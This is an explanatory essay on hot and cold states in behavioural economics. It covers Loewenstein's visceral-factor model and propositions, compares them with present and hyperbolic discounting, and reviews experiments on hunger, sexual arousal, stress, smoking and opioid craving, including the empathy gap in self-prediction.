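# Hot and cold states: visceral factors, projection bias and which preferences should count

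## What hot and cold states are

After a large lunch, a person resolves to skip dessert at dinner. That evening, hungry again, the same person orders chocolate cake with the main course. The diner learned nothing new about cake or calories during the afternoon, but hunger made the wish for cake much stronger. Psychologists and economists who study such reversals say that the diner made the resolution in a cold state and placed the order in a hot state.

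A person is in a hot state when a drive, emotion, pain or craving is strong at the moment of choice or judgement, and in a cold state when it is weak or absent. Each drive or feeling has its own hot and cold states, so a person can be cold with respect to hunger and hot with respect to anger at the same time. The distinction applies whenever people in one state make a decision that will affect them in another, as they do when they plan a diet, try a drug for the first time or tell a doctor in advance how to treat them.

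Much of the vocabulary comes from George Loewenstein, an economist and psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Out of Control* (1996), he asked why people act against what they see as their own interest, often knowingly. He traced the problem to what he called visceral factors.

### Visceral factors and tastes

A visceral factor feels good or bad in itself (usually bad) and changes how much a person wants particular things relative to others. Hunger is unpleasant and makes food more attractive. Anger is also unpleasant, and it makes people more inclined to be aggressive. Loewenstein's examples include hunger, thirst, sexual desire, moods and emotions, physical pain, drug craving, sleepiness, fatigue and depression.

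Loewenstein distinguishes visceral factors such as hunger from tastes, the economist's term for what makes one person prefer fish and another prefer steak. He concedes that the formal mathematics would allow hunger to count as an input into tastes, but he thinks treating it that way would hide four differences between the two.

The most important difference between visceral factors and tastes concerns welfare. It is obvious whether a person would be better off hungry or full, with consumption held fixed, but whether they would be better off loving opera instead of jazz is an abstract philosophical question. Visceral factors also rise and fall predictably with outside circumstances, such as hours without food, and leave no permanent change in how a person is disposed to behave, whereas experience and reflection change tastes lastingly. Visceral factors typically change faster than tastes,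 though a long depression fits this pattern poorly. Lastly, Loewenstein holds that visceral factors depend on chemical regulation in the brain, while tastes depend on stored information about what is worth having. This is his most speculative contrast, and he based it partly on the fact that a single drug, fluoxetine, seemed to moderate disorders as varied as overeating, phobias and compulsive shopping.

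The line between visceral factors and tastes is not clean, because each can influence the other. Someone who loves barbecued chicken will feel hungry at the smell of charcoal and sauce, and the pleasure of eating the chicken while hungry will strengthen the taste for it.

### State-dependent utility

Economists express the same idea with state-dependent utility, written u(c,s), the value of consuming c when the person is in state s. In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) count as consumption any physical experience that matters to present well-being, including noise or kidney dialysis. The state is anything that shifts a person's tastes, such as hunger, peer pressure or how accustomed a patient has become to dialysis, so visceral factors are one kind of state among several. Bushong (2025), in the lecture slides *Behavioral Economics*, gives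 two examples, u(pie, hungry) > u(pie, full) and u(coat, cold) > u(coat, warm), where "cold" refers to the weather.

We can illustrate both marks of a visceral factor in this notation with invented numbers for the diner. When full, the diner has utility 0 without cake and 2 with it. When hungry, the diner has utility −4 without cake and 4 with it. Hunger lowers utility without cake from 0 to −4, which is its direct effect on feeling. It also raises the gain from eating the cake from 2 to 8, which is its effect on wanting.

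Suppose eating the cake also harms the diner's later health, which lowers utility by 5 whether the diner is full or hungry. Eating it while full yields 2 − 5 = −3, so the diner should refuse. Eating it while hungry yields 8 − 5 = 3, so the diner should accept. The diner should therefore make opposite choices at two o'clock and at eight, even though the utility function hasn't changed. Eating when hungry is not a mistake, and neither is taking a painkiller when in pain. Loewenstein says explicitly that rational choice has to take visceral factors into account.

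The error may occur at lunch, if the diner judges the evening's cake by the afternoon's appetite, expects a value of −3 and resolves to abstain when the correct figure is 3. In that case the resolution was the mistake, and ordering the cake corrected it. But if the later cost is 10, the cake is a bad idea even for a hungry person (8 − 10 = −2), and the diner may know this at the table and order it anyway. Loewenstein describes this gap as one between a good's actual value, which is the value a person's behaviour implies, and its desired value, which is the value the person regards as being in his or her interest. An observer who sees only the resolution and the order cannot tell whether the diner made a bad forecast, lapsed in self-control or sensibly changed plans.

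### From mild to overwhelming

According to Loewenstein, whether a visceral factor does harm depends mainly on its intensity. His running example is sleepiness. A slightly sleepy person leaves work early or skips an evening out, which isn't self-destructive. At a moderate level, people sleep in to avoid the brief misery of getting up, despite the consequences for the rest of the day, and they try to prevent this with tricks such as putting the alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom. At the extreme, people fall asleep without choosing to, even while driving.

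The effects of fear and anger also change with intensity. A little fear leads to sensible precautions, while a lot leads to panic or immobility. Loewenstein associates the everyday idea of irrationality with the middle of the range, where people notice themselves acting against their own judgement and later say they don't know what got into them. Self-control matters only in this middle range. At lower intensities people feel reasonable, and at higher ones they don't feel that they decided anything.

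Some feeling helps people make good decisions. Loewenstein points to children born unable to feel pain, whose parents have to watch them constantly. Rick and Loewenstein (2008), in *The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior*, distinguish emotions strong enough to shut out deliberation from moderate ones that contribute to it. They describe a card game in which two of four decks paid well but carried occasional large losses. Players with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, went back to those decks sooner than other players after a large loss, and often went bankrupt. The researchers who ran the game took this to mean that the patients understood the risk but lacked the fear that would have kept them away. Rick and Loewenstein acknowledge that other psychologists have criticised the study.

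The scale's obvious weakness is that it has no units. If the only evidence that someone's hunger was moderate is that they behaved impulsively, calling it moderate does not explain the behaviour. Loewenstein proposes measuring the factor separately from the behaviour, for instance by hours without food, and experimenters have since done this.

### Three ways in which attention narrows

As a visceral factor intensifies, attention and motivation contract in three respects.

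In a hot state, a person's preferences narrow towards the good that would relieve the visceral factor. A hungry person thinks mostly about food, and other goods lose their value. When the hunger is intense enough, the person will trade almost any amount of those goods for a little food. Loewenstein cites a report on cocaine users for whom sleep, money, family and survival lost all significance during a binge.

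They also contract towards the present, though Loewenstein limits this claim to certain choices. A hungry person is impatient to eat now rather than later, even if tomorrow's hunger will be just as bad. But they should be no more impatient than anyone else about money (provided it cannot buy food), or when choosing between food tomorrow and food the day after.

That restriction separates his account from the better-known idea of present bias, which means giving extra weight to anything immediate, whatever the good and whatever the person's bodily state. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, set out the usual form, in which utility now counts in full and utility x periods away is multiplied by βδˣ, where δ is an ordinary discount factor and a β below 1 produces the bias. Either account can explain the broken resolution about dessert. Loewenstein and Carbone (2024), in *Self-control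 ≠ temporal discounting*, still maintain that failures of self-control come from a conflict between feeling and deliberation, not from present bias.

Finally, people's attention narrows to themselves. Loewenstein argues that people who are hungry, in pain or craving a drug tend to become selfish, and interrogators exploit this by using sleeplessness and thirst to make prisoners betray their comrades.

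Hunger is the easiest factor to manipulate when testing these claims, and the results are uneven. Skrynka and Vincent (2019), in *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards*, tested 50 people twice, once after a recent meal and once after a ten-hour fast. Participants chose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, with chocolate bars, money or song downloads as the reward. The researchers then calculated the delay at which each reward lost half its value. When participants were hungry, the median delay fell from 35 days to 3 for food, from about 90 to 40 for money, and from about 40 to 12 for music. On the study's logarithmic scale for discount rates, the effect on money and music averaged about a quarter of the effect on food. A song download cannot relieve hunger, so this spillover counts against Loewenstein's claim that the impatience stays with the associated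 good.

A newer experiment found no such spillover. In *Domain-specific effects of hunger on attention and choice*, March, Ting and colleagues (2026) had 70 people fast overnight on two occasions and gave them a protein shake on one of them. In each session, participants made 190 choices between tasty and healthy foods, 190 between a smaller book coupon sooner and a larger one later, and 190 between options favouring themselves and options favouring a charity, while an eye-tracker recorded where they looked. The team had predicted that hunger would make people choose more greedily, impatiently and selfishly, but only the food choices changed. Hungry participants looked more at the tempting options, but this led them to choose those options more often only when they were choosing food.

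The two experiments differ in ways that could matter. March and colleagues paid a bonus that depended on people's choices, whereas Skrynka and Vincent's participants knew they would not receive anything they chose. But the delays for the book coupons were counted in whole months, which makes a preference for immediate rewards hard to detect. The finding that hunger narrows people's focus towards food looks secure. It is doubtful that hunger also makes people more impatient about everything else, and where that effect has appeared, it is much weaker.

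The claim that hot states make people selfish has the least support. *Acute hunger does not always undermine prosociality* (2019) reports four studies with a total of 795 people. Hunger had a very small effect when one person alone decided how to divide something (d = 0.108, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small) and no significant effect in games where the outcome depended on several players. The 197 people in a fifth study firmly believed that hunger makes people less generous. However, Loewenstein's examples are interrogations and a falling aeroplane in which only half the oxygen masks had dropped. Skipping breakfast is much less intense, so these studies weaken the claim for ordinary hunger but do not test the extreme cases.

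### One person with two sets of preferences

Several economists have built models that divide a person into separate selves, such as the "planner" and "doers" of Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin. In such a model, the diner would be a prudent self at lunch and a greedy one at dinner. Loewenstein regards this division as a metaphor, because two real agents would both scheme, and only the far-sighted self does. People move the alarm clock across the room to make themselves get up, but nobody who sleeps in on Monday disables the clock to make sure of sleeping in on Tuesday. In his view, the "impulsive self" is only a name for the pull of whichever visceral factor is strong at the time, while the far-sighted self stands for something that persists, the person's steady assessment of his or her own interest.

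People's preferences differ between hot and cold states, and in each state they misjudge what they would prefer in the other. The same person, for example, ranks cake differently when hungry and when full. Loewenstein and colleagues find that people usually foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate how much. Between hot and cold states, this error is called the empathy gap, and calm people make it too. In an interview for Social Science Space's *George Loewenstein on Hot and Cold Affect* (2022), Loewenstein said that people make their worst mistakes in cold states, because they cannot imagine how they would behave in hot ones.

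The idea is much older than the terms. Ashraf, Camerer and Loewenstein (2005), in *Adam Smith, Behavioral Economist*, point out that Smith saw behaviour as a struggle between the "passions", such as hunger, sex, fear, anger and pain, and an "impartial spectator", an imagined onlooker through whose eyes people can judge themselves. Loewenstein's 1996 paper quotes Smith on a man who trembles at the height of passion because he is about to break rules that "in all his cool hours, he had resolved never to infringe". In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), this is a man of "furious resentment" who wants to kill an enemy over what may have been a slight provocation, but Loewenstein took the passage for Smith's own confession, presumably about sexual desire. Smith returned to the phrase later in the book, where he wrote that the passions drive or seduce a man into breaking rules that he approves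 of in his "sober and cool hours".

In context, the passage goes further than Loewenstein needed. Smith thought that if the angry man had never considered such a killing before, his rage would have convinced him that it was just. Passion can corrupt a person's judgement as well as overpower it, so Smith trusted general rules, which people form by watching how others behave and settle on before passion takes hold. He did not think calm people see themselves clearly either. Once the passion has passed, "the man of to-day" can look at yesterday's conduct almost as a stranger would, but he often prefers not to because it is so disagreeable to think ill of himself.

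## How visceral factors change what people choose

Adam Smith saw that passion could overrule a person's judgement, but he offered no way to predict how strongly it would do so or for which goods. In a 1996 paper, Loewenstein tried to answer both questions with a small formal model and seven propositions. These explain why people break their own plans, and they do not assume that people are impatient in general.

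### The model

A conventional economic model values a plan by what the person will consume at each moment. Loewenstein adds the level of every visceral factor at that moment:

U = Σₜ u(xₜ₁, …, xₜₙ, aₜ₁, …, aₜₘ, t)

U is the total utility of the plan, the x terms are the amounts of each good consumed at time t, and the a terms are the levels of the visceral factors at that time. This is state-dependent utility, with the state described by a list of visceral levels. In an experiment, an a term might be the number of hours without food, or whether there is food in the room.

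In this general form any visceral factor can affect any good, so a toothache could change the value of food, music and company all at once. The propositions mostly use a simpler version, in which at most one visceral factor affects each good:

U = Σₜ u(v₁(xₜ₁, aₜ₁, t), …, vₙ(xₜₙ, aₜₙ, t))

The new term, v(x,a,t), is the value of having amount x of a good after a delay of t, when the relevant visceral factor is at level a. For food, v depends on what is on offer, how hungry the person will be and how long the wait is. The outer function u represents broader preferences, such as between dining out and dancing.

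The value v rises with the amount and falls with the delay. A higher a can raise or lower v, because hunger makes a good meal better and having nothing to eat worse. Loewenstein sets the zero point of a at the level where going without the good neither helps nor hurts. In the earlier example, a is zero when the diner is full.

So far v is only the actual value that behaviour implies. Loewenstein also needs the desired value, which he writes vᵈ. With both, we can say that someone who eats the cake preferred it more than they thought right, whereas with v alone we could say only that they preferred it.

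### The seven propositions

Loewenstein called his claims propositions to stress that they were tentative. In plain words, they are:

1. The stronger a visceral factor is now, the further the actual value of the relevant good departs from its desired value.
2. When people will feel a visceral factor only in the future, they plan to give the good roughly the value they think it deserves.
3. If a visceral factor becomes stronger both now and later, people shift towards having the associated good now.
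4. A visceral factor that people feel now has a mild effect on their decisions for the future, even if it will be gone by then.
5. People underestimate how much visceral factors will affect their own future behaviour.
6. As time passes, people forget how much visceral factors affected their past behaviour, which comes to puzzle them.
7. The first six propositions also hold between people, with another person in the place of one's later self. For example, people become less generous than they would like to be as their own hunger or pain grows.

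Propositions 5 to 7 concern misjudgements of oneself and others, which the next section takes up. The first four concern choice.

In the formula for proposition 1, a′ is a higher visceral level than a, and both are above the zero point. If vᵈ(x′, a′, 0) = vᵈ(x, a, 0), then v(x′, a′, 0) > v(x, a, 0). Suppose a woman thinks that a biscuit when she is very hungry and a full dinner when she is slightly hungry are equally worth having. The biscuit will still influence her behaviour more, because she is hungrier when she faces it.

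In proposition 2, the same two situations lie in the future (t > 0). If the desired values are equal, the actual values are approximately equal too. She does not yet feel the hunger, so she can give it whatever weight she thinks right when she plans. This is why people can decide after lunch not to buy sweets for the evening.

Under Proposition 3, if v(x, a, 0) = v(x′, a, t), then v(x, a′, 0) > v(x′, a′, t) when a′ > a. For example, a slightly hungry man might be indifferent between one sandwich now and two sandwiches in three hours. If he were much hungrier at both times, he would take the one sandwich now, even though he would want the two just as badly later. Because the proposition doesn't involve desired value, experimenters can test it directly by observing choices, without asking the man what he believes is good for him.

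Proposition 4 does not fit the separable equation, in which only the hunger at a given moment affects the value of food at that moment. Loewenstein therefore adds a term for the present level, v(x, a, t, a_now), so that current hunger can also affect the value of food at later times. His standard example is that people buy more groceries when they shop on an empty stomach. He also suggests that people who are ill cancel appointments for later in the week and then feel well the next day. He expected this effect to be minor compared with those in the other six propositions, but a closely related error is the whole subject of the later projection-bias model.

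### Impulsiveness without present bias

Propositions 1 and 2 together explain how people break resolutions. At lunch, the diner gives the evening's hunger the weight it seems to deserve and resolves to skip dessert. By evening the diner is hungry, the actual value of cake rises above its desired value, and the diner orders the cake. Loewenstein points out that proposition 3 alone is enough to make people switch to the immediate reward.

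Present bias also predicts broken resolutions, so we need a case where the two accounts disagree. Suppose a person can have a reward worth 6 now or one worth 8 tomorrow. If the person multiplies the value of anything delayed by 0.7, the later reward counts as 5.6, and the person takes the 6. This is true whether the reward is a cake or a voucher. A week earlier, both rewards were delayed, so the person was comparing 4.2 with 5.6 and planned to wait.

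If we ignore ordinary discounting, someone with no present bias passes over a sealed voucher worth 6 and waits for the 8, because the voucher arouses no appetite. A cake may also be worth 6 from a distance, but its smell raises *a* and lifts its actual value to 10, so the person takes it. Like someone with present bias, this person planned to wait and broke the plan, but only for the cake and only after smelling it.

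Taking the cake is the right choice if the smell has made eating it so enjoyable that the person would also, on reflection, value it at 10. Loewenstein claims that the desired value rises by less, say to 7, so the person takes the cake while believing that it would be better to wait for the 8.

Loewenstein argues that discounting alone cannot explain impulsiveness. People commonly act on impulse when they are hungry, sexually aroused, angry or afraid, and a discount factor that applies equally to everything cannot explain why those conditions matter. It also cannot explain why seeing or smelling a good makes people impulsive even when the delay before they can have it has not changed.

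### Contact with the good

Cookie shops vent the smell of baking into shopping malls. Loewenstein argues that the smell works by making shoppers hungry. It does not bring the reward closer in time, because a shopper who smells the cookies could have bought one just as quickly a minute earlier. The example is only suggestive, because people also learn from the smell that there is a shop nearby.

Better evidence comes from experiments by the psychologist Walter Mischel, which Loewenstein reinterprets. Mischel and his colleagues showed children a better and a worse prize, then left each child alone in a room with a bell. The child could ring for the experimenter at any time and get the worse prize, or wait for the experimenter to return unprompted and get the better one. Children found it harder to wait when either prize was in front of them, including the better one. On a discounting account,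 seeing the better prize should, if anything, have helped them wait. Loewenstein's explanation is that the sight and smell of any treat made the children hungrier and, by proposition 3, greater hunger makes people favour the treat that is available sooner.

Children waited longer when the experimenters showed them a photograph of the delayed prize instead of the prize itself. Loewenstein suggests that the picture reminded them what they were waiting for without increasing their appetite. They also waited longer when told to ignore the sweets, or to think of chocolate bars as little brown logs. These results fit his account, but he infers the children's hunger from how long they waited. The results could equally mean that children find waiting easier when their attention is elsewhere, whether or not their appetite has changed.

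Loewenstein used childbirth as an example involving pain. In a 1984 study by Christensen-Szalanski, most of the pregnant women said they wanted to avoid anaesthesia, and most of them changed their minds after labour began. Women who had given birth before also changed their minds, so inexperience was not the whole explanation. Christensen-Szalanski attributed the reversals to hyperbolic discounting, in which people give a reward much more weight as it gets close. Loewenstein replied that some women should then have changed their minds shortly before labour, and none did. This is a good argument against a smooth hyperbolic curve, but it is weaker against the simpler form of present bias in the worked example, which discounts all delayed outcomes by the same factor and so also predicts no change until the pain begins.

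Loewenstein extends the argument from appetite to fear. Doctors generally understand the dangers of smoking, but those whose specialties are close to the lung are more likely to quit. He thinks seeing blackened lungs every day makes them more afraid without teaching them anything new about the risk.

Loewenstein accepts that time matters. Drawing on animal research, he proposes that expecting a reward very soon can create something like an appetite, and that short delays lead to impulsiveness when they have this effect. In *Pavlovian impatience*, Burghoorn, Scheres and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered test of a similar idea in people and found that anticipating an immediate reward increased approach behaviour. This supports Loewenstein's mechanism but makes his theory harder to distinguish from present bias. If immediacy alone can arouse people, both accounts predict that they will sometimes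 grab a reward even when they can't see or smell it.

### Whether arousal spills over to unrelated goods

In the separable equation, hunger changes only the value of food. This matches Loewenstein's view that a visceral factor makes people impatient only for the good it relates to. If hunger or sexual arousal also made people impatient for vouchers, a hot state would be much like temporary present bias, and the two people in the worked example would behave alike.

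In their hunger experiment, Skrynka and Vincent compared six possible patterns, ranging from no change in impatience for any reward to an equal change for all of them. Under Loewenstein's restriction, hunger would change impatience only for food, but some of the increase extended to money and song downloads. The increase was about as large for music (d = 0.62) as for money (d = 0.63), so a wish to buy food with the money does not explain it. Skrynka and Vincent also cite an experiment by Li in which the scent of cookies, the cue in Loewenstein's example, made people more likely to choose a cinema ticket over a book token.

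March and colleagues found that hunger changed only food choices, which seems to support the restriction, but their estimates are less decisive. The estimated effect on impatience was almost as large as the effect on food choice (0.188 against 0.198 in log odds), but it was not statistically significant because its margin of error was wider. However, when they fitted a model of the decision process to the data, hunger changed how people weighed the options' attributes only in the food task.

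In contrast, *Always Gamble on an Empty Stomach* (de Ridder, Kroese and colleagues, 2014) found that hungry people were better at appreciating large future rewards. Skrynka and Vincent note that the hungry group was also more patient about food, which is hard to reconcile with other work. They suspect the anomaly may have arisen because the experiment compared different people instead of the same people hungry and fed.

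The evidence on other kinds of deprivation is similarly mixed. In *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*, Downey, Haynes and colleagues (2022) calculated 54 effects from 23 studies of people and animals deprived of food, water, sleep, drugs or money. The effects ranged from −1.98 to 1.81 on a scale similar to d, where positive numbers mean more impatience. Sleep loss had almost no effect (−0.21 to 0.07). The effects for opioids were larger (0.42 to 1.72), but participants in those studies only imagined being deprived.

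Smokers allow a cleaner comparison, because experimenters can check abstinence by measuring carbon monoxide in the breath and can offer either cigarettes or money. Only four of the eleven human studies in the review concluded that abstinence made smokers more impatient, and one of those found this in only some participants. Two of the four measured impatience for both rewards, and neither found the larger effect for cigarettes that Loewenstein would expect. Among 30 smokers who had abstained for at least 13 hours, the effect was 0.42 for money and 0.35 for cigarettes. Among 28 who had abstained for a day, it was 0.64 for money and 0.22 for cigarettes. The rewards in both studies were hypothetical. The three studies in which smokers could receive real money found no change in their impatience for it, although the sums were small.

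In one of those three studies, 11 smokers who had gone without cigarettes for a day valued cigarettes now more highly relative to money later, but became no more impatient when both options were money. Loewenstein's restriction predicts this pattern. But the smokers also had to stay in the laboratory for several hours afterwards and could smoke only the cigarettes they had won, which gave them an unusually strong reason to want some. In another experiment, smokers who were earning money by abstaining became less keen on immediate cigarettes, so a person's plans can outweigh craving.

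The animal studies in the review cast doubt on proposition 3. Eight rats were slightly more patient about water when thirsty, and food deprivation did not change how patient pigeons were about food. Hungry monkeys became more impatient for the drug phencyclidine, which looks like spillover. All of these samples were tiny. The effect of hunger on patience about food is better supported in people. *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* describes an experiment by Kirk and Logue in which people who drank soup beforehand became more willing to wait for a larger amount of apple juice.

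### Sexual arousal and money

The boldest claims about spillover concern sex. Van den Bergh, Dewitte and Warlop (2008), in *Bikinis Instigate Generalized Impatience in Intertemporal Choice*, found that sexual cues made people less willing to wait for money and other rewards. The effect was stronger in people with a more sensitive reward system, and satiation weakened it. In one experiment, men handled either bras or T-shirts. According to Live Science's *The Bikini Effect Makes Men Impulsive*, the researchers ruled out distraction as the cause because the men's thinking and creativity improved after the sexual cues. They concluded that a single reward system in the brain handles sex, money and food, so arousing it with one makes people want the others sooner.

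In *Can Victoria's Secret Change the Future?*, Kim and Zauberman (2013) proposed a different mechanism, that arousal makes future delays feel longer. They showed 59 heterosexual male students photographs of lingerie models or of objects such as rocks and trees. The students then adjusted a line on a screen to show how long periods of up to 23 months felt, and those who had seen the models drew longer lines. An experiment with 76 men, which used female athletes as the comparison, had the same result. In that experiment, the photographs had no effect on how long a drawn line looked.

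To connect felt time with choice, the researchers asked 116 men how much they would want for waiting 3 or 12 months for a $65 gift certificate. Men who had seen the pictures of models asked for more, but the pictures accounted for only about 3% of the variation in impatience. The link between felt time and impatience was also uncertain (p = 0.08). In another experiment, 54 men marked on a line how happy they would be to receive $100. Sexual pictures lowered their ratings for money in a month from 102 to 85 millimetres, but did not change their ratings for money today.

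In that result, the immediate reward kept its value and the later one lost some, whereas in the worked example the smell of cake raises the value of the immediate reward. Kim and Zauberman found, with 180 men, that frightening pictures also made future time feel longer. If arousal of any kind has this effect, it should make people more impatient about almost everything, and Loewenstein's restriction would be wrong. But all the rewards were imaginary, and the researchers suggested that food might have produced more desire for the immediate option.

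In *Arousal and Economic Decision Making*, Jahedi, Deck and Ariely (2016) found that sexual images did not make men significantly less patient in choices with real payments. They had 144 men make 80 decisions each and showed them a picture before every one. Ninety-one men saw explicit sexual images and 53 saw everyday objects. Some decisions were between amounts such as $10 now and $10.50 in a week. The men who saw sexual images reported much more arousal (2.74 against 1.14 on a five-point scale), but they chose the larger sum 63.7% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the others. Their choices between healthy and unhealthy snacks did not differ significantly either. However, the wait was only a week, whereas Kim and Zauberman had asked about waits of 3 and 12 months, for which a stretched sense of time might matter more.

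Related research on sexual cues gives further reason for caution. *Romance, risk, and replication* examined studies in which romantic or sexual pictures made men say they would spend more on showy goods or take more risks. A meta-analysis found strong signs that researchers had published selectively or had tried different analyses until one gave a significant result. Eight new studies with over 1,600 participants then failed to reproduce the effects. None of these studies measured impatience, but they used the same kind of manipulation as the studies that did.

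Sexual pictures do seem to interfere with a simpler kind of self-restraint, the ability to hold back a quick response. In *Sexual Stimuli Cause Behavioral Disinhibition in Both Men and Women*, Wiemer, Kurstak and colleagues (2023) asked 37 men and 38 women to respond quickly to one signal and hold back at another while pictures appeared in the background. Both groups failed to hold back most often when the pictures were sexual. This result neither supports nor undermines Loewenstein's claim about preferences, because a person can respond too fast without valuing the present more.

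### Stress, and what is left of the restriction

Stress gives the clearest test across many experiments, because getting money now does nothing to relieve it. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 effects from 11 experiments that put people under stress, for instance by making them hold a hand in very cold water or give a speech to people judging them. It found no overall effect of stress on impatience about money (−0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.57 to 0.20, where positive values mean more impatience), whether or not the money was real. An earlier meta-analysis of 16 studies had reported a moderate to large effect, but most of those studies did not induce stress, and many relied on questionnaires about stress in people's lives.

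For hunger, Loewenstein's restriction therefore holds as a claim about the size of the effect, which is larger for food than for other goods. For sexual arousal, nicotine withdrawal and stress, the tests with real money give no good reason to believe in a general effect on patience. They do not rule out all spillover, however, because the interval in the meta-analysis on stress includes a small increase in impatience. Outside hunger, there is also surprisingly little evidence that a visceral factor makes people more impatient even for the good that would satisfy it, as the results for cigarettes show.

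### Impatience without arousal

George Ainslie, a psychiatrist who helped develop the theory of hyperbolic discounting, objects that much short-sighted behaviour involves no hot state. His examples in *The Picoeconomics of Addiction* (2018) are ordinary procrastination and knowingly saving too little for retirement over months or years. He adds that one short-sighted urge can defeat another, as when someone is too lazy to carry out a foolish plan.

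His most precise example concerns people who would prefer $50 now to $100 in three years, but $100 in nine years to $50 in six. The pattern persists when researchers add a month to every date. Excitement at the thought of immediate money might explain the original choice, but it is hard to see how money a month away could excite people.

A standard hyperbolic formula reproduces these choices. It divides a reward by 1 + kD, where D is the delay and k measures impatience. If k is 0.5 per year, $50 now is worth $50 and $100 in three years is worth $40. Adding a month to both delays lowers the values to about $48 and $39, so the person still prefers the smaller sum. If the $50 comes in six years and the $100 in nine, the values are $12.50 and $18.20, and the person prefers the larger sum. Applying a single factor of 0.7 to everything delayed cannot reproduce this pattern. After the extra month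 the factor applies to both sums, and ordinary discounting treats a three-year gap the same whenever it begins, so the preference would be the same after one month as after six years.

A defender of the visceral account could reply that procrastination does involve a feeling, a mild dislike of the task. This is plausible for an unpleasant phone call, but if every faint reluctance is a visceral factor, hardly any behaviour could be evidence against the theory. The reply also doesn't explain the $50 choice. The finding that people approach a reward when they anticipate getting it immediately doesn't explain it either, because nothing in the postponed choice is immediate.

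Ainslie grants that appetites and emotions, once aroused, raise the value of their objects. He objects to treating arousal as the general cause of short-sightedness, which means that arousal and discounting can both affect the same person. In the worked example, someone who discounts the later reward to 5.6 and also smells the cake would compare 10 with 5.6. Sealing the cake in a box would lower the 10 to 6, and the person would still take the cake.

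## How people misjudge themselves in another state

People will seal a cake in a box to avoid temptation only if they expect the smell to tempt them, and because of the empathy gap they usually underestimate the temptation. This error matters because the easiest time to guard against a hot state is before it begins, when a calm person sees little need to.

### Direction and object

Empathy gaps occur in two directions. In a cold-to-hot gap, a calm person underestimates how differently they will feel and choose once aroused. People who have just eaten a large meal, for example, overestimate how well they will resist food when they are hungry again. In a hot-to-cold gap, an aroused person underestimates how much their preferences will change when the feeling passes. A hungry person may think a large piece of chocolate cake would be just as tempting after a full meal.

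People make these errors about their own future, their own past and other people. Loewenstein proposed that people who decide on someone else's behalf give little weight to what that person is feeling, and that people who are hungry or in pain tend to imagine that others are too.

In *Changing Places* (2013), Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues argue that the gap arises because people cannot observe most of what an emotion does to them. Emotions direct attention, make some things seem closer, affect how people interpret ambiguous events and incline them towards particular actions. A calm person can easily picture a snarling dog but finds it much harder to picture being unable to attend to anything else, and that narrowing of attention is a large part of what fear does.

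### What a changed answer can show

Most experiments on the empathy gap compare people's answers to the same question in a hot state and a cold one. A difference between the answers does not always mean that anyone has misjudged anything.

Suppose an experimenter asks the diner from the earlier example how much they would pay for a slice of cake to eat right away. The diner offers $2 after lunch and $8 just before dinner. Neither answer is a mistake, because hunger changes what the cake is worth to them.

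Now suppose the experimenter asks, at the same two times, about a slice that the diner will eat tomorrow evening when hungry. The diner will be equally hungry then no matter when the experimenter asks. If the diner offers $4 after lunch and $7 before dinner, at least one of the forecasts is wrong. To find out which, the experimenter has to see what the diner will pay tomorrow evening.

The diner may also be trying to make a good impression. After lunch they may say they would refuse the cake while privately doubting it, and when hungry they may care less about looking restrained. Real payments help with this problem because a diner who answers just to look good then loses either money or cake.

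### Labour pain, opioids and cigarettes

In *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, Christensen-Szalanski (1984) studied women who changed their minds about anaesthesia during labour, a standard example of a cold-to-hot gap. Loewenstein concluded that the women had been too casual about a pain they did not yet feel.

But the women had stated a non-binding wish, which is different from a forecast. A woman might fully expect to ask for anaesthesia and still hope to manage without it. If so, labour changed what she wanted or weakened her resolve, but her reversal does not show that she predicted wrongly. The reversals among experienced mothers do not settle the matter, because they do not show what those mothers had expected.

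An experiment with patients recovering from heroin addiction comes closer to a proper test. *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) describes how Badger and colleagues followed 13 patients for eight weeks. The patients were taking buprenorphine, an opioid that doctors prescribe to hold off withdrawal and craving. They made real choices between sums of money and an extra dose of buprenorphine that they would receive in five days, when their next regular dose would be overdue.

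Patients placed a median value of $60 on a future extra dose when they chose just before taking a dose, and so were craving, but $35 when they chose just after one. Patients who were craving valued an immediate extra dose at $75.

Every choice about the future dose concerned the same moment of need, so satisfied and craving patients should have valued it equally. The best estimate of what the dose was worth to someone who needed it is $75, and the satisfied patients' forecast of $35 was much further below that than the craving patients' $60. Present bias cannot explain the gap between $35 and $60, because the wait was five days in both cases, but it could explain some or all of the gap between $60 and $75. The patients also had money at stake, which makes it less likely that they were trying to impress the clinic. The study's main weakness is that it had only 13 patients.

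Researchers often cite a different paper for this result, *Mild opioid deprivation increases the degree that opioid-dependent outpatients discount delayed heroin* (Giordano, Bickel and colleagues, 2002). That study measured how quickly imaginary heroin and money lost value with delay, and did not ask patients to value an extra dose. The two papers have the same six authors and the same number of patients, and both describe eight-week experiments with buprenorphine, so they probably report on the same people and should not count as independent evidence.

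Giordano and colleagues gave patients five days' worth of buprenorphine at once, which prevents withdrawal for about four days. On the fifth day, patients answered questions either before their next dose or two hours after it. Each patient did this four times in each state over eight weeks. The deprivation was mild, with patients rating their withdrawal symptoms at 3.6 before a dose and 2.4 after one, on a scale from 0 to 9. Even so, $1,000 lost half its value to them over a delay of 33 weeks when they were deprived, compared with 62 weeks when they were not. For $1,000 worth of heroin, the delays were 12 and 21 weeks.

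These figures show more than the impatience that withdrawal causes, because the researchers had told patients to choose as they would have done before treatment or while actively using opioids. Patients in both states were trying to imagine the same condition, so if they had been able to set their present state aside, a dose of buprenorphine two hours earlier would have made no difference. The results come from half of the participants, because the other 13 dropped out or failed to stay off opioids.

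*Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers* (Sayette, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2008) divided 98 smokers into three groups. Two groups, one craving and one not, predicted how they would respond in a later session when their craving would be high. The third group served as a comparison. Smokers who were not craving underestimated how strong their later urge to smoke would be. The study was larger than the childbirth study and, unlike it, could compare forecasts of the same state made by people who were craving and people who were not.

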